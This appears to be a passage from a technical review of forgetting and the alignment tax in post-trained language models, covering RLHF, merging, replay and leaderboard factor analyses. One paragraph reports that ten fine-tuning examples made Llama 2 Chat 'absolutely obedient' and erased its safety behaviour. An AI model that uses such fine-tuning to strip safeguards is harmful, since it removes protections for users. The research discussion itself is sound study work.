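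Chen and colleagues also built a simulation that used bell curves to represent a model's old and new skills. When the model had one curve for both skills, SFT forgot slightly less than reinforcement learning. When it had a separate curve for each, reinforcement learning could shift the new curve and leave the old one alone, while SFT drew probability away from the old one. Reinforcement learning also began to forget as the researchers moved the new skill further from what the model could already do.

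The learning rate complicates this result too. In the simulation with two curves, SFT used a learning rate 15 times that of reinforcement learning. At the lower rate, SFT did not learn the new skill in the time allowed.

### The conflict with early RLHF

InstructGPT seems to show the opposite pattern, since the largest model did much worse on SQuADv2 after plain RLHF than after SFT. Ouyang and colleagues' results across model sizes, again with worked examples in the prompt, complicate this comparison.

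| Test | 1.3 billion: SFT / RLHF | 6 billion: SFT / RLHF | 175 billion: SFT / RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuADv2 | 46.6 / 48.1 | 53.9 / 52.3 | 65.9 / 52.0 |
| DROP | 23.8 / 21.6 | 31.0 / 27.1 | 35.9 / 27.8 |
| French to English | 24.7 / 21.7 | 31.8 / 30.0 | 35.1 / 26.6 |
| HellaSwag | 51.6 / 53.0 | 65.7 / 67.1 | 74.1 / 75.9 |

RLHF did better than SFT on HellaSwag at every model size and on SQuADv2 at the smallest. The large deficits appear only at 175 billion parameters, on tests with written answers. The two columns also come from different SFT runs, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of RLHF.

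#### Learned rewards

The type of reward is a plausible reason for the conflict. A program that checks answers gives A and B the same reward if both are correct. A learned reward model almost never gives two answers exactly the same score, and a slight preference for B's style can change the outcome.

Suppose the reward model scores B just 0.1 higher than A, which corresponds to a predicted 52.5% chance that raters prefer B. InstructGPT's KL penalty coefficient was $\beta = 0.02$. In the ideal solution of the RLHF objective, the odds of B against A rise by a factor of $e^{0.1/0.02}$, or about 148, from 1:4 to 37:1. If the wrong answers also disappear, the KL divergence from the starting model is about 2.14, close to the 2.30 for training only on B. Real training stops well short of this solution, but reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs can evidently take it far from its starting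 point when one style earns a higher reward.

Over-optimisation, in which a model learns to produce answers that score well without being better, could add to the damage. OpenAI used the same small reward model for every size of language model, which would fit the larger losses at 175 billion parameters. But contractors still preferred the large RLHF model's answers to customers' requests over the SFT model's, so if over-optimisation caused the losses, it harmed reading and translation without making those answers less popular.

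#### Length and step size

InstructGPT's reinforcement learning was also fairly long, with 256,000 sampled answers, or roughly eight per prompt. Length probably matters, because the smallest model's reading scores fell when OpenAI trained it for twice as long, even with pretraining data mixed in.

SFT may have been at less of a disadvantage in InstructGPT than in later experiments. For the largest model, the SFT learning rate was about 0.000005, and OpenAI tried reinforcement learning rates between half and three quarters of that. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, the SFT rate was 40 times the reinforcement learning rate. InstructGPT's SFT also used a batch size of only 8. Joshi and colleagues later found that settings like these limit forgetting, although the same learning rate can have different effects in models of such different sizes.

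OpenAI also tested the other explanation, the KL penalty. Even increasing the penalty a hundredfold did not fully restore the smallest model's reading scores, so a small divergence on the training task does not always protect other skills.

OpenAI did not test how learned rewards, over-optimisation or relative step sizes affected these losses. None of these experiments isolated the effect of the reward. That would require training the same model twice on the same prompts, once with a learned reward and once with a verifiable one, and comparing the two versions' old skills at equal KL divergence.

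## Whether lost skills are erased or hidden, and what restores them

When instruction tuning or RLHF lowers a test score, the skill may still be in the weights. InstructGPT's instruction-tuned model, for example, could still do the reading test DROP when the prompt included worked examples. A different prompt, a little training or a small change to the weights can restore a hidden skill. If training has erased the skill, the model has to learn it again, which takes roughly as much training as it did the first time.

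The saving in relearning puts a number on the difference:

$$S = 1 - \frac{C_{\text{relearn}}}{C_{\text{learn}}}$$

Here $C_{\text{learn}}$ is the amount of training the model first needed to reach a given score, and $C_{\text{relearn}}$ is the amount it needs to reach that score again after losing the skill. If it first needed 10,000 examples and later needs 500, the saving is 95% and most of the skill had survived. A saving near zero suggests that the skill was erased.

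Recovery experiments can mislead about whether a skill was erased or hidden. If the recovery examples contain the tested facts, the model may just be learning them again. A failed recovery doesn't prove that the skill was erased either, because another prompt or other examples might have worked.

### Facts that survived a collapse

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, controlled the facts a model learned by training it from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 fictitious people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, and the researchers taught the model to answer questions about them. Then they trained it on 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 of the 62,500 steps of this second training, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

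The researchers saved copies of the model throughout this training to find out what had survived. They gave each copy one pass through half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The practice questions didn't contain the tested answers, so a model that had lost those facts would have scored close to zero. After the practice, the copy from step 150 scored nearly 100%, and the copy from the end of training scored 96%, compared with 11% without the practice.

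Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They conclude that the model kept its knowledge but lost its "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular kind of question.

Their evidence from a real chat model is weaker. Ten examples that recast Llama 2 7B Chat as an absolutely obedient agent lowered its safety score from 100% to 0%. Ten harmful requests paired with refusals then raised the score to about 99%, although safety training typically uses over 100,000 examples. But a model that refused every request would also score 100%, and refusing is easy to learn, so the ten refusals may have taught the skill again rather than restored a hidden one.

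### How one change can hide many facts

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found how so many facts can disappear at once. They also used fictitious biographies, but divided the possible answers to each kind of question into two sets. One group of old facts had answers only from the first set, and the new facts had answers only from the second. As the model learned the new facts, its recall of that group collapsed. Recall then partly recovered without further training on the old facts, and finally declined slowly.

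For each old question $a$, the researchers split the change in the model's scores into two parts:

$$z_a(t) - z_a(0) = c(t) + v_a(t)$$

Here $z_a(t)$ is the list of scores that the model gives all possible answers after $t$ training steps. The shared part, $c(t)$, is the average change over old questions of the same kind, and $v_a(t)$ is the remainder, which is specific to the question.

Suppose the right answer is Boston, and the model scores Boston 8, Denver 6 and Lyon 5. Further training on only French cities then adds 4 to every French city's score, whatever the question. Lyon now wins with 9, but Boston still beats Denver, and removing the extra 4 points restores the right answer. If training had instead lowered Boston's own score to 4, removing a change shared by all French cities would not restore the right answer.

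When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared part, the collapse disappeared but the slow decline remained, so the new training had quickly hidden the old facts while erasing them only gradually.

The partial recovery comes from normalisation, which rescales the network's internal activity to a fixed size, so a large shared component leaves less room for the details that distinguish one fact from another. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, it needs those details, so further training shrinks the shared component.

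The researchers then tested OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model, on real facts it could already recall. They trained one copy on invented people with randomly assigned employers and cities, and another on real products whose manufacturers it couldn't name. Both copies got worse at recalling the old facts, but only the one trained on invented people recovered. A product's type is a clue to its maker, so the shared shift probably stayed useful and training never reversed it.

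In both cases, removing a single direction from the change to each weight matrix brought back most of the hidden facts. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts, but once the model had partly learned them, the edited version recalled more old facts than an unedited version with the same accuracy on new facts.

The new answers in these experiments were unlike the old ones, which makes a shared shift more likely. When the new answers came from both sets, recall of the old facts declined gradually instead of collapsing suddenly. Instruction data has varied answers, so it may cause more of this gradual decline, although its uniform style could also produce a shared shift.

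### Returning a tuned model to web text

In *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?* (2024), Zhang, Cao and colleagues tested whether models could recover from ordinary instruction tuning. They trained Llama 2 base models with 7 billion and 13 billion weights on the Alpaca instruction data for ten passes. They then trained the tuned models on about 40,000 passages of web text, with as many tokens as one pass of the instruction data. To avoid teaching new facts, they chose passages that a Llama model already predicted well. After this training, the models again predicted other web text about as well as the base models did.

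On MMLU and the science test ARC, most of the tuned 7B versions scored below the base model. After the web text, versions from about the first four passes matched or beat the base model, but later ones still fell short. The 13B model fell short after only two passes. Zhang and colleagues call the early losses pseudo forgetting and the later ones actual forgetting. They suspect the later losses came from overconfidence and memorisation of the training examples.

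The early result is good evidence that the first passes hid knowledge without erasing it. The later result is less certain, because different recovery data might have brought back more. The effects are also small, since the 7B model's MMLU scores all fell between about 41% and 47%. Both tests were multiple choice, so some of the gains over the base model may come from handling that format better.

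### Knowledge kept, instructions lost

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector*, tested the same knowledge in two forms. In the knowledge form, the model completes a sentence such as "The capital city of Japan is". In the instruction form, it must pick Tokyo from a numbered list. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat on six tasks in turn, including code, mathematics and meeting summaries. On general tests outside the training data, accuracy fell by 10.2 points in the instruction form but rose by 1.9 in the knowledge form.

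Adding worked examples to the prompt, the usual remedy, lowered the trained model's average score by 14.7 points. Someone who had tried only a better prompt might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

Jiang and colleagues looked for the missing ability inside the network. They gave the model prompts with worked examples and averaged the output of each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. They then scrambled the example answers and replaced each head's output, one head at a time, with its average. They summed the averages of the ten heads whose replacement did most to restore the right answer, and called the result the "instruction vector". On a test of common sense, adding this vector raised accuracy from 24% to 68% without any examples in the prompt. Adding it to the model after further training also recovered lost performance, so the researchers concluded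 that newly learned behavior had masked the old skill.

They also used the vector to prevent the loss. They added it at the start of training and gradually phased it out, using a KL penalty to keep the model's answers close to those it gave with the vector.

| Average score | Before training | Ordinary training | With the vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General tests, no examples | 52.8 | 48.7 | 54.8 |
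| General tests, with examples | 54.3 | 26.7 | 45.9 |
| The six trained tasks | 18.7 | 47.6 | 47.2 |

The vector prevented all loss of general ability when the prompt had no examples and about 70% of the loss when it did. It lowered scores on the trained tasks by less than half a point. These results come from one model, and *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that forgetting varies greatly between models. The paper also reports that preserving similar vectors during training improved both general ability and learning from examples in the prompt.

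As with many of the medical models, fine-tuning here weakened instruction following more than knowledge.

### Averaging the weights before and after RLHF

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, looked for ways to remedy the losses from preference training. They instruction-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion weights, then trained it to be helpful and harmless. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each, and the researchers trained the model on those answers.

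As the reward rose, scores on reading comprehension and French-to-English translation kept falling. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell. The model was learning from its own answers, which often protects old skills, but those answers were selected using a learned reward.

Lin and colleagues compared these remedies:

- stopping the training early
- penalising changes to the weights
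- training only small added matrices (LoRA)
- penalising changes to the model's predictions
- keeping a moving average of the weights during training
- averaging the weights from before and after RLHF

They also tested replay of pretraining text and, with another reinforcement learning algorithm, a stronger KL penalty. All the remedies reduced the tax but gave up some reward. Averaging the weights gave the best balance in nearly every comparison, and it requires no further training. The averaged model is

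$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{RLHF}}$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the instruction-tuned model and $\theta_{\text{RLHF}}$ is the model after RLHF. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the instruction-tuned model, and setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the RLHF model.

#### Why an average might keep both skills

Averaging the two models can keep most of the reward gain while avoiding most of the skill loss. Suppose the old skill is at its best at $\theta_0$, the reward is highest at $\theta_{\text{RLHF}}$, and each falls off with the square of the distance from its best point. An averaged model that lies a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_{\text{RLHF}}$ then has $\alpha^2$ of the loss and $1-(1-\alpha)^2$ of the gain. Halfway between the two, it has 25% of the loss and 75% of the gain.

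Lin and colleagues offer another explanation, based on a simplified model of classification. Suppose each network relies on $n$ features of its input, any of which can fail, and the two networks have $n_o$ features in common. For similar tasks, their formula implies that the average is as accurate as a single network with

$$m = \frac{2n^2}{n+n_o}$$

features. With 20 features each and 5 in common, the average performs like a network with 32. With all 20 in common it gains nothing. A network with more features is less likely to have enough of them fail together to produce a wrong answer.

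The theory predicts that averaging does not help when tasks are unrelated. Translation and friendly conversation are quite different, but both need good representations of words, which the lower layers of a network supply, so the theory predicts that averaging will help most in those layers. When the researchers averaged only the first 8 of the 26 layers, both the reward and the test scores improved, and the result held for three RLHF algorithms.

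They then let the lower, middle and upper layers have different values of $\alpha$ and tried this on Zephyr-7B-β, an open chat model trained with DPO. Its reading score rose from 37.5 to 38.9 and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2, while its win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 8.1% to 9.3%. These gains are small, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the tax remained.

They recommended $\alpha = 0.2$, which keeps only a fifth of the change that RLHF made to the weights, and reported that it reduced the tax without hurting alignment. This is surprising because, by the simple calculation above, only 36% of the reward gain would remain.

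### Merging during training

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, found a clearer trade-off. They trained Qwen1.5 and Llama 3 models with up to 8 billion weights, mainly by DPO on about 61,000 preference pairs. Merging the finished model with the instruction-tuned model it started from restored its benchmark scores, on average to above those of the starting model. But the merged model scored significantly lower than the finished model on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, which measure how well judges like a model's answers. A stronger KL penalty led to the same trade-off.

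A single merge can only choose a compromise between two finished models. Lu and colleagues therefore merged at every training step:

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} + (1-\lambda)\,F\big(\Delta\theta^{(t)}\big) + \lambda\,F\big(\theta_{\text{SFT}}-\theta_{\text{base}}\big)$$

$\Delta\theta^{(t)}$ is the update that preference training would normally make. The last term is the change that instruction tuning made to the base model, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. $F$ sets randomly chosen numbers to zero. Each step improves the reward while pushing the model in the direction of its earlier instruction tuning.

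One version of this method beat one-off merging and the other remedies tested across 12 benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. Changing the training itself can therefore avoid some of the losses that come with merging afterwards.

Online merging and Lin and colleagues' averaging both use the instruction-tuned model as their reference point. They can protect what that model could do, but they cannot directly restore specialist knowledge that instruction tuning had already hidden or erased.

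### When merging fails

Harmon and colleagues found merging less reliable, and differences in set-up could explain the conflict. The two successful studies each took a model that had been through a fairly short stage of preference training and merged it with its own starting point. Harmon and colleagues covered much more varied training, including long runs on reasoning and further pretraining on code and mathematics. Such training can move the weights further from where they started. The simple calculation for averaging is less reliable when the weights are far apart, because the models in between may be worse than both of the models being merged.

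The measures also differ. Harmon and colleagues counted questions that a model used to answer correctly but later got wrong. A merged model can regain its old average score and still get many such questions wrong.

The fictitious biographies show that merging can fail even when the knowledge is still there. Zheng and colleagues tried subtracting part of the early weight change and compared the result with other remedies:

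| Remedy | Old questions | New questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11.2% | 99.9% |
| Replaying old questions that the model generated | 18.9% | 99.9% |
| Subtracting part of the early weight change | 22.6% | 99.4% |
| Freezing the lower layers | 44.2% | 99.9% |
| Replaying 20% of the old data | 76.9% | 99.9% |
| Replaying 50% of the old data | 80.6% | 99.9% |

Subtraction recovered little of the knowledge, although the recovery test had shown that about 96% of it was intact. A more aggressive subtraction raised accuracy on the old questions to 30.8% but lowered accuracy on the new ones to 95.8%.

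### Replaying earlier data

Replay, which mixes earlier training data into the new data, was the best remedy in that comparison. The model still lost the old skill in the first training steps, but replay helped it recover the skill later. Replay works less well when the old data is unavailable. When the model had to generate the old questions itself, fewer than a fifth were valid and distinct and matched real ones.

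Replay also depends on how well the old data covers the skills in question. Zheng and colleagues replayed the task they wanted to protect, while Lin and colleagues had to draw a random sample from OpenLLaMA's 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens. Even with four times as much replayed text as RLHF data, replay beat weight averaging only on reading comprehension and did worse on common sense and translation. Lin and colleagues suspect that the sample contained too little text relevant to some skills. InstructGPT's pretraining mix recovered most of its losses on tests with worked examples, but developers can't easily tell in advance which rare skills a sample will miss. Outsiders can't use replay for many open models because the pretraining data isn't public.

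### What successful repairs imply

The skill losses in these models were an avoidable result of post-training, because several repairs found weights that come close to combining instruction following with the models' other skills. Jiang and colleagues' training preserved general ability with almost no loss on the new tasks, and online merging raised both benchmark and preference scores above those of the other remedies.

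Other repairs do give up part of the gain. Judges liked Lu and colleagues' models less after one-off merging. Freezing layers works best when the new tasks resemble the old ones. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, freezing three layers of a Llama 3 model raised its average score on a varied series of tasks from 47.4 to 53.2, but freezing them when the model had to learn new facts lowered its success rate from 62.5% to 53.8%.

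## What statistical studies across many models show

Most of the experiments so far involved a handful of models. Public leaderboards list scores for thousands, and some researchers use these scores to look for a few underlying skills, such as reasoning or instruction following. They can then compare tuned models with base models on each skill. This method requires no new training, but the researchers can't control how the models were trained.

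### From scores to skills

If models that do well on one mathematics test also tend to do well on another, and on science questions, a single skill may lie behind all three results. Factor analysis, which psychologists have long used to study human intelligence, expresses this as an equation. The score of model $m$ on benchmark $j$ is

$$y_{mj} = b_j + \sum_k \lambda_{jk}\,\theta_{mk}$$

Here $\theta_{mk}$ is the model's level of skill $k$, and the weight $\lambda_{jk}$, called a loading, is how strongly the benchmark depends on that skill. The constant $b_j$ is the score of a model whose skills are all at zero, which usually means average. Some studies add a second equation for the skills themselves:

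$$\theta_{mk} = \alpha_{fk} + \beta_{k1}\log s_m + \beta_{k2}\log t_m + \beta_{k3}\log s_m \log t_m$$

The model has $s_m$ weights and saw $t_m$ training tokens. The family effect $\alpha_{fk}$ covers everything about family $f$ that size and tokens don't explain, including the quality of its data and its post-training. (In practice the sum also goes through an S-shaped curve, which keeps predicted scores between chance level and 100%.)

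Suppose there are two skills, reasoning ($R$) and instruction following ($I$), and three benchmarks. A base model has $R=1$ and $I=-1$, and its tuned version has $R=0.5$ and $I=1$.

| Test | Equation | Base model | Tuned model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | $40 + 10R + 3I$ | 47 | 48 |
| Science | $50 + 8R$ | 58 | 54 |
| Instruction following | $45 + 12I$ | 33 | 57 |

The mathematics score rises by a point even though reasoning has fallen, because better instruction following also raises the score. Both versions have the same size and number of tokens, so the changes in $R$ and $I$ are differences in $\alpha$. A skill model could therefore reveal a loss that a single benchmark score does not show.

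However, the scores don't uniquely determine the skills. If we replace $R$ with a new skill, $M = R + 0.3I$, the mathematics equation becomes $40 + 10M$ and the science equation becomes $50 + 8M - 2.4I$, and every score in the table stays the same. But tuning raises $M$ from 0.7 to 0.8, whereas it lowered $R$ from 1 to 0.5, so the same scores are consistent with tuning either improving or harming the first skill, depending on how that skill is defined.

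Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024) prove in *Sloth* that their skill model has this ambiguity in general. Researchers need an extra rule to choose among the equivalent descriptions. They can prefer the description in which each benchmark depends on few skills, or tie each skill to one benchmark. In the example, the first skill shows a loss if it is tied to science and a gain if it is tied to mathematics.

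### An early study of 29 models

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a broad public benchmark collection. Three factors accounted for 82% of the variation in scores. The researchers named them comprehension, language modelling (how well a model predicts text) and reasoning, based on the tasks that loaded on each. The table gives each factor's correlations with model size and instruction tuning, with 95% intervals.

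| | Comprehension | Language modelling | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model size (log) | 0.70 (0.46 to 0.85) | 0.49 (0.16 to 0.72) | 0.51 (0.19 to 0.73) |
| Instruction tuning | 0.23 (−0.13 to 0.54) | −0.50 (−0.72 to −0.17) | 0.44 (0.11 to 0.69) |

Instruction-tuned models were better at reasoning and worse at predicting text. Their worse text prediction is unsurprising, since instruction tuning no longer trains the model to continue ordinary text. Neither result suggests a loss of specialist depth, because the reasoning factor, on which these models did better, includes mathematics and MMLU.

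The correlations say less about tuning than they seem to. Every model known to have had RLHF had also had instruction tuning, so the study can't separate the two. More importantly, the published factor scores for OpenAI's models, in standard deviations, show where the reasoning result comes from:

| OpenAI model | Language modelling: GPT-3 / InstructGPT | Reasoning: GPT-3 / InstructGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
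| ada | −0.51 / −4.00 | −0.57 / −0.54 |
| babbage | −0.14 / −1.65 | −0.57 / −0.58 |
| curie | 0.10 / −0.99 | −0.44 / −0.49 |
| davinci (text-davinci-002) | 0.13 / 0.45 | −0.02 / 3.11 |

In the three smaller pairs, reasoning hardly differs. Only the largest pair shows a gain, and that pair doesn't share its pretraining: OpenAI made text-davinci-002 by tuning a version of Codex, which had extra pretraining on code. Without text-davinci-002 and its successor, text-davinci-003, the correlation between tuning and reasoning calculated from the published scores falls from 0.48 to 0.21, which with 27 models could easily be chance. (The 0.48 is slightly higher than the 0.44 that Burnell and colleagues report.)

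The three-factor model also fitted the data poorly by the usual measures, as the researchers expected with only 29 language models. A second, Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, found much the same three factors. This supports the grouping of the tasks, but it adds no evidence about tuning because it used the same 29 models.

### One large general factor

With more models, a single general factor explains most of the variation in benchmark scores. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected scores for 77 base models from 21 families. They used principal component analysis, which finds the few weighted combinations of scores that capture most of the variation. The first combination, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, captured nearly 80%. The next two, which emphasised mathematics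 and code, brought the total to about 97%.

Their scaling law says that each family turns training compute into these capabilities at its own rate:

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f$$

$S_m$ is the model's set of capabilities, $C_m$ is its training compute, and $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ describe the family. Within a family, compute accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the first component. The capabilities also predicted performance on harder tasks well. The researchers accurately predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from data on models weaker than GPT-3.5.

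The study doesn't show what instruction tuning does, because its main analysis excluded tuned models to avoid the complications they bring. A separate analysis of tuned models found a similar structure, but this doesn't show whether any model gained or lost a skill. Ruan and colleagues also predict the effects of "post-training interventions," but these are ways of prompting and sampling a finished model, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning, and involve no further training.

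*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that the general factor found in earlier studies correlates so strongly with model size that it may be a proxy for size rather than an ability. The paper proposes a statistical model in which size is a cause of the skills. The second equation above treats size this way, so the remaining family effect is more likely to reflect training.

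### Does instruction tuning lower reasoning?

*Sloth* combines the two equations. Its slopes are the same for all families, and only $\alpha$ differs. With three skills and 12 benchmarks, each new family therefore adds three unknown numbers instead of 12. This lets the researchers predict a large model's scores from those of a small model in the same family. The data covers 30 families, which the analysis treats as 53 by counting base and tuned versions separately.

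The skills identified were reasoning, "knowledge" and instruction following. Reasoning is the closest of these to domain depth because it includes mathematics, GPQA and MMLU. Instruction tuning strongly improved instruction following in all the model families shown but had no clear effect on knowledge.

The paper's caption for the figure comparing base and tuned models describes a moderate negative effect on reasoning, but according to the main text, there is "no clear rule" and tuning can raise or lower reasoning. The text gives no average effect or margin of error, and the figure shows only the families with the most models. These skill estimates also come from models on both versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had just 15 families in common.

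*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) restates the claim more firmly, saying that *Sloth* found instruct models worse at reasoning. Two of its four joint first authors had also led *Sloth*. The main text of *Sloth* is the better source to cite, and it supports only a mixed effect of unknown size.

The instruction-following skill isn't very stable either. When Maia Polo and colleagues allowed two skills instead of three, it merged with the others and the benefit of tuning was no longer visible. The interpretation also failed with four skills. The researchers report that the mixed result for reasoning held in all three versions.

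#### Yi-1.5 and its chat version

Cai and colleagues used a larger dataset of 285 models from 170 families and added estimates of uncertainty. They settled on four skills and tied each to one benchmark: MATH for mathematics, IFEval for instruction following, HellaSwag for common sense and BBH for logical and linguistic reasoning.

To demonstrate the method, the researchers compared the family effects of Yi-1.5, a set of open models, with those of its chat version. The chat models were clearly better at instruction following. Differences in the other skills were small, with perhaps a slight gain in mathematics. The comparison is fair because the two versions share their pretraining, but it covers only one family in three sizes. The researchers plot probable values for the effects but don't put a number on the difference.

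This need not conflict with the negative effect in the *Sloth* caption. If the mathematics skill is tied to MATH, anything that raises the MATH score counts as mathematical skill, including answers that are easier for the grader to read. *Sloth* bases its reasoning skill on many tests. As in the invented example, the choice between these definitions could turn a small loss into a small gain.

The slopes show how each skill grows with size and data:

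| Skill | Size | Tokens | Size × tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 0.84 | 0.38 | −0.04 |
| Logic and language (BBH) | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.01 |

Cai and colleagues say that instruction following depends less on size and data than the other skills do, as we would expect if it comes mainly from post-training. But the size column applies only to models trained on 1 trillion tokens, assuming that size is in billions and tokens in trillions, as the study's table of optimal budgets implies. With 15 trillion tokens, as for Llama 3, the slope for instruction following is $0.19 + 0.154 \times \ln 15$, or about 0.61, which is higher than the 0.50 for mathematics. Better pretraining may therefore account for much of a recent model's instruction following.

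#### The same effect at every size

Both studies assume that tuning shifts a skill by the same amount in small and large models, because the slopes are shared and only $\alpha$ can change. Early results contradict this. RLHF harmed Anthropic's small models but not its large ones, and in Burnell and colleagues' scores the smaller InstructGPT models lost far more in language modelling than the largest did. If tuning lowered a skill by 1 in a family's small model and raised it by 1 in the large one, the estimated effect would be about zero. Cai and colleagues suggest letting the slopes differ between families, which would need more models per family than their average of 1.7.

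### The base model as a common cause

Scores can also rise and fall together because models share a base model. Fine-tuned versions of a strong base tend to do well at both mathematics and instruction following, even if neither skill affects the other. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, treat the base model as a confounder, a common cause that must be held fixed. They traced 3,360 of the 4,576 models on the second Open LLM Leaderboard to their original base.

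Next, the researchers ran a separate principal component analysis for each of the eight most common base models. Five gave nearly the same components, but Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 0.5B gave different ones. Pooling the whole leaderboard hides these differences. They could also fill in missing scores for versions of Qwen2.5 14B more accurately from that group alone than from the full leaderboard.

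For the causal analysis they used four of the five similar bases, two from Llama and two from Qwen, and looked for an order among the skills. In this order, training that changes an earlier skill also changes the later ones, but not the reverse. The method has two steps:

1. For each base, find the combinations of benchmark scores that vary independently among its fine-tuned versions.
2. Try every ordering of these combinations. Keep the one for which the part of each combination that earlier ones don't explain is most nearly the same for all four bases.

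The resulting order runs from general problem-solving (BBH and MMLU-Pro) to instruction following (IFEval) to advanced mathematics (the hardest MATH problems). If this order is right, training a model to follow instructions should improve its mathematics, the opposite of the suspected tradeoff.

In a small direct test described on their project page, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned three models on about 500 IFEval instructions, and scores on the hardest MATH problems rose. They suggest that the models may have become better at following the test's instructions rather than at mathematics. The link from instruction following to mathematics also held when they added two smaller base models, but the first skill became a contrast between general reasoning and instruction following, with one counting against the other. Whether a tradeoff appears among the skills can therefore depend on which base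 models are included.

The design does not control for another common cause, the model that each entry was directly tuned from. Many leaderboard entries started from a model that someone had already tuned, and Jin and colleagues traced these back to the original base. The Llama 3 8B group may therefore mix models built on Meta's raw base with models built on its Instruct version. The latter would probably do better at both IFEval and MATH, so the two scores would rise together even if neither skill influenced the other. Controlling for the immediate parent as well would remove this problem.

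### What leaderboards leave open

In a skill model, as in simple subtraction of scores, the difference between a tuned family's effect and a base family's effect isolates post-training only when both versions come from the same pretrained model. The skill model also adds assumptions about how skills combine, but it reduces noise by pooling several benchmarks.

Selective publication can create a tradeoff among published models that training did not cause. Suppose tuning is equally likely to raise or lower reasoning and, independently, equally likely to raise or lower instruction following. If developers publish every model except those that got worse at both, they publish three of the four equally likely outcomes, and the two changes have a correlation of −0.5 among the published models. Developers also choose which base models to tune, so tuned models may have started from better bases.

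Leaderboard entries are also not all independent observations. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, studied more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, many of them fine-tuned, merged or compressed copies of a few base models. Information about who submitted a model and how they documented it explained about 9% of the variation relevant to rankings, more than the model's architecture or type of tuning did. The benefit of size on raw scores varied between contexts by nearly as much as its average, while the effect of size on a general factor was far more stable. Leaderboards are therefore better evidence for a link between model size and general capability than for an effect of tuning on a particular skill.

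Hardy and colleagues report that, after their controls, post-training practices can move scores on some benchmarks in opposite directions. This is consistent with a tradeoff, but they identified these practices from leaderboard labels, and models with the same label can have very different training.

Test conditions can also differ between models. The Open LLM Leaderboard gives every model the same questions, but its second version lets submitters decide whether to use a chat template. In tests by Wu and colleagues, that choice alone changed some Qwen base models' mathematics scores by more than 20 points. If tuned entries use the template more often, the family effect will include the effect of the template.

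Good statistical fit doesn't show which skills are real. Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures of ability. The one with the best conventional fit ranked a right answer above a wrong one 77% of the time on answers not used in fitting. A simpler structure, with one general ability and a separate one for each benchmark, did so 95% of the time.

The names of the skills are also interpretations. HellaSwag counts towards comprehension in Burnell and colleagues' study, knowledge in *Sloth* and common sense in Cai and colleagues' study. TruthfulQA counts towards reasoning in Burnell and colleagues' study and instruction following in Cai and colleagues'. The "knowledge" skill in *Sloth* is mostly common sense and school science, so it can't show whether tuning affects recall. Burnell and colleagues included a test of recall, WikiFact, but it loaded on comprehension, and a test of legal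 reasoning loaded almost equally on comprehension and reasoning. None of these studies identified a separate skill for recall, medicine or law.
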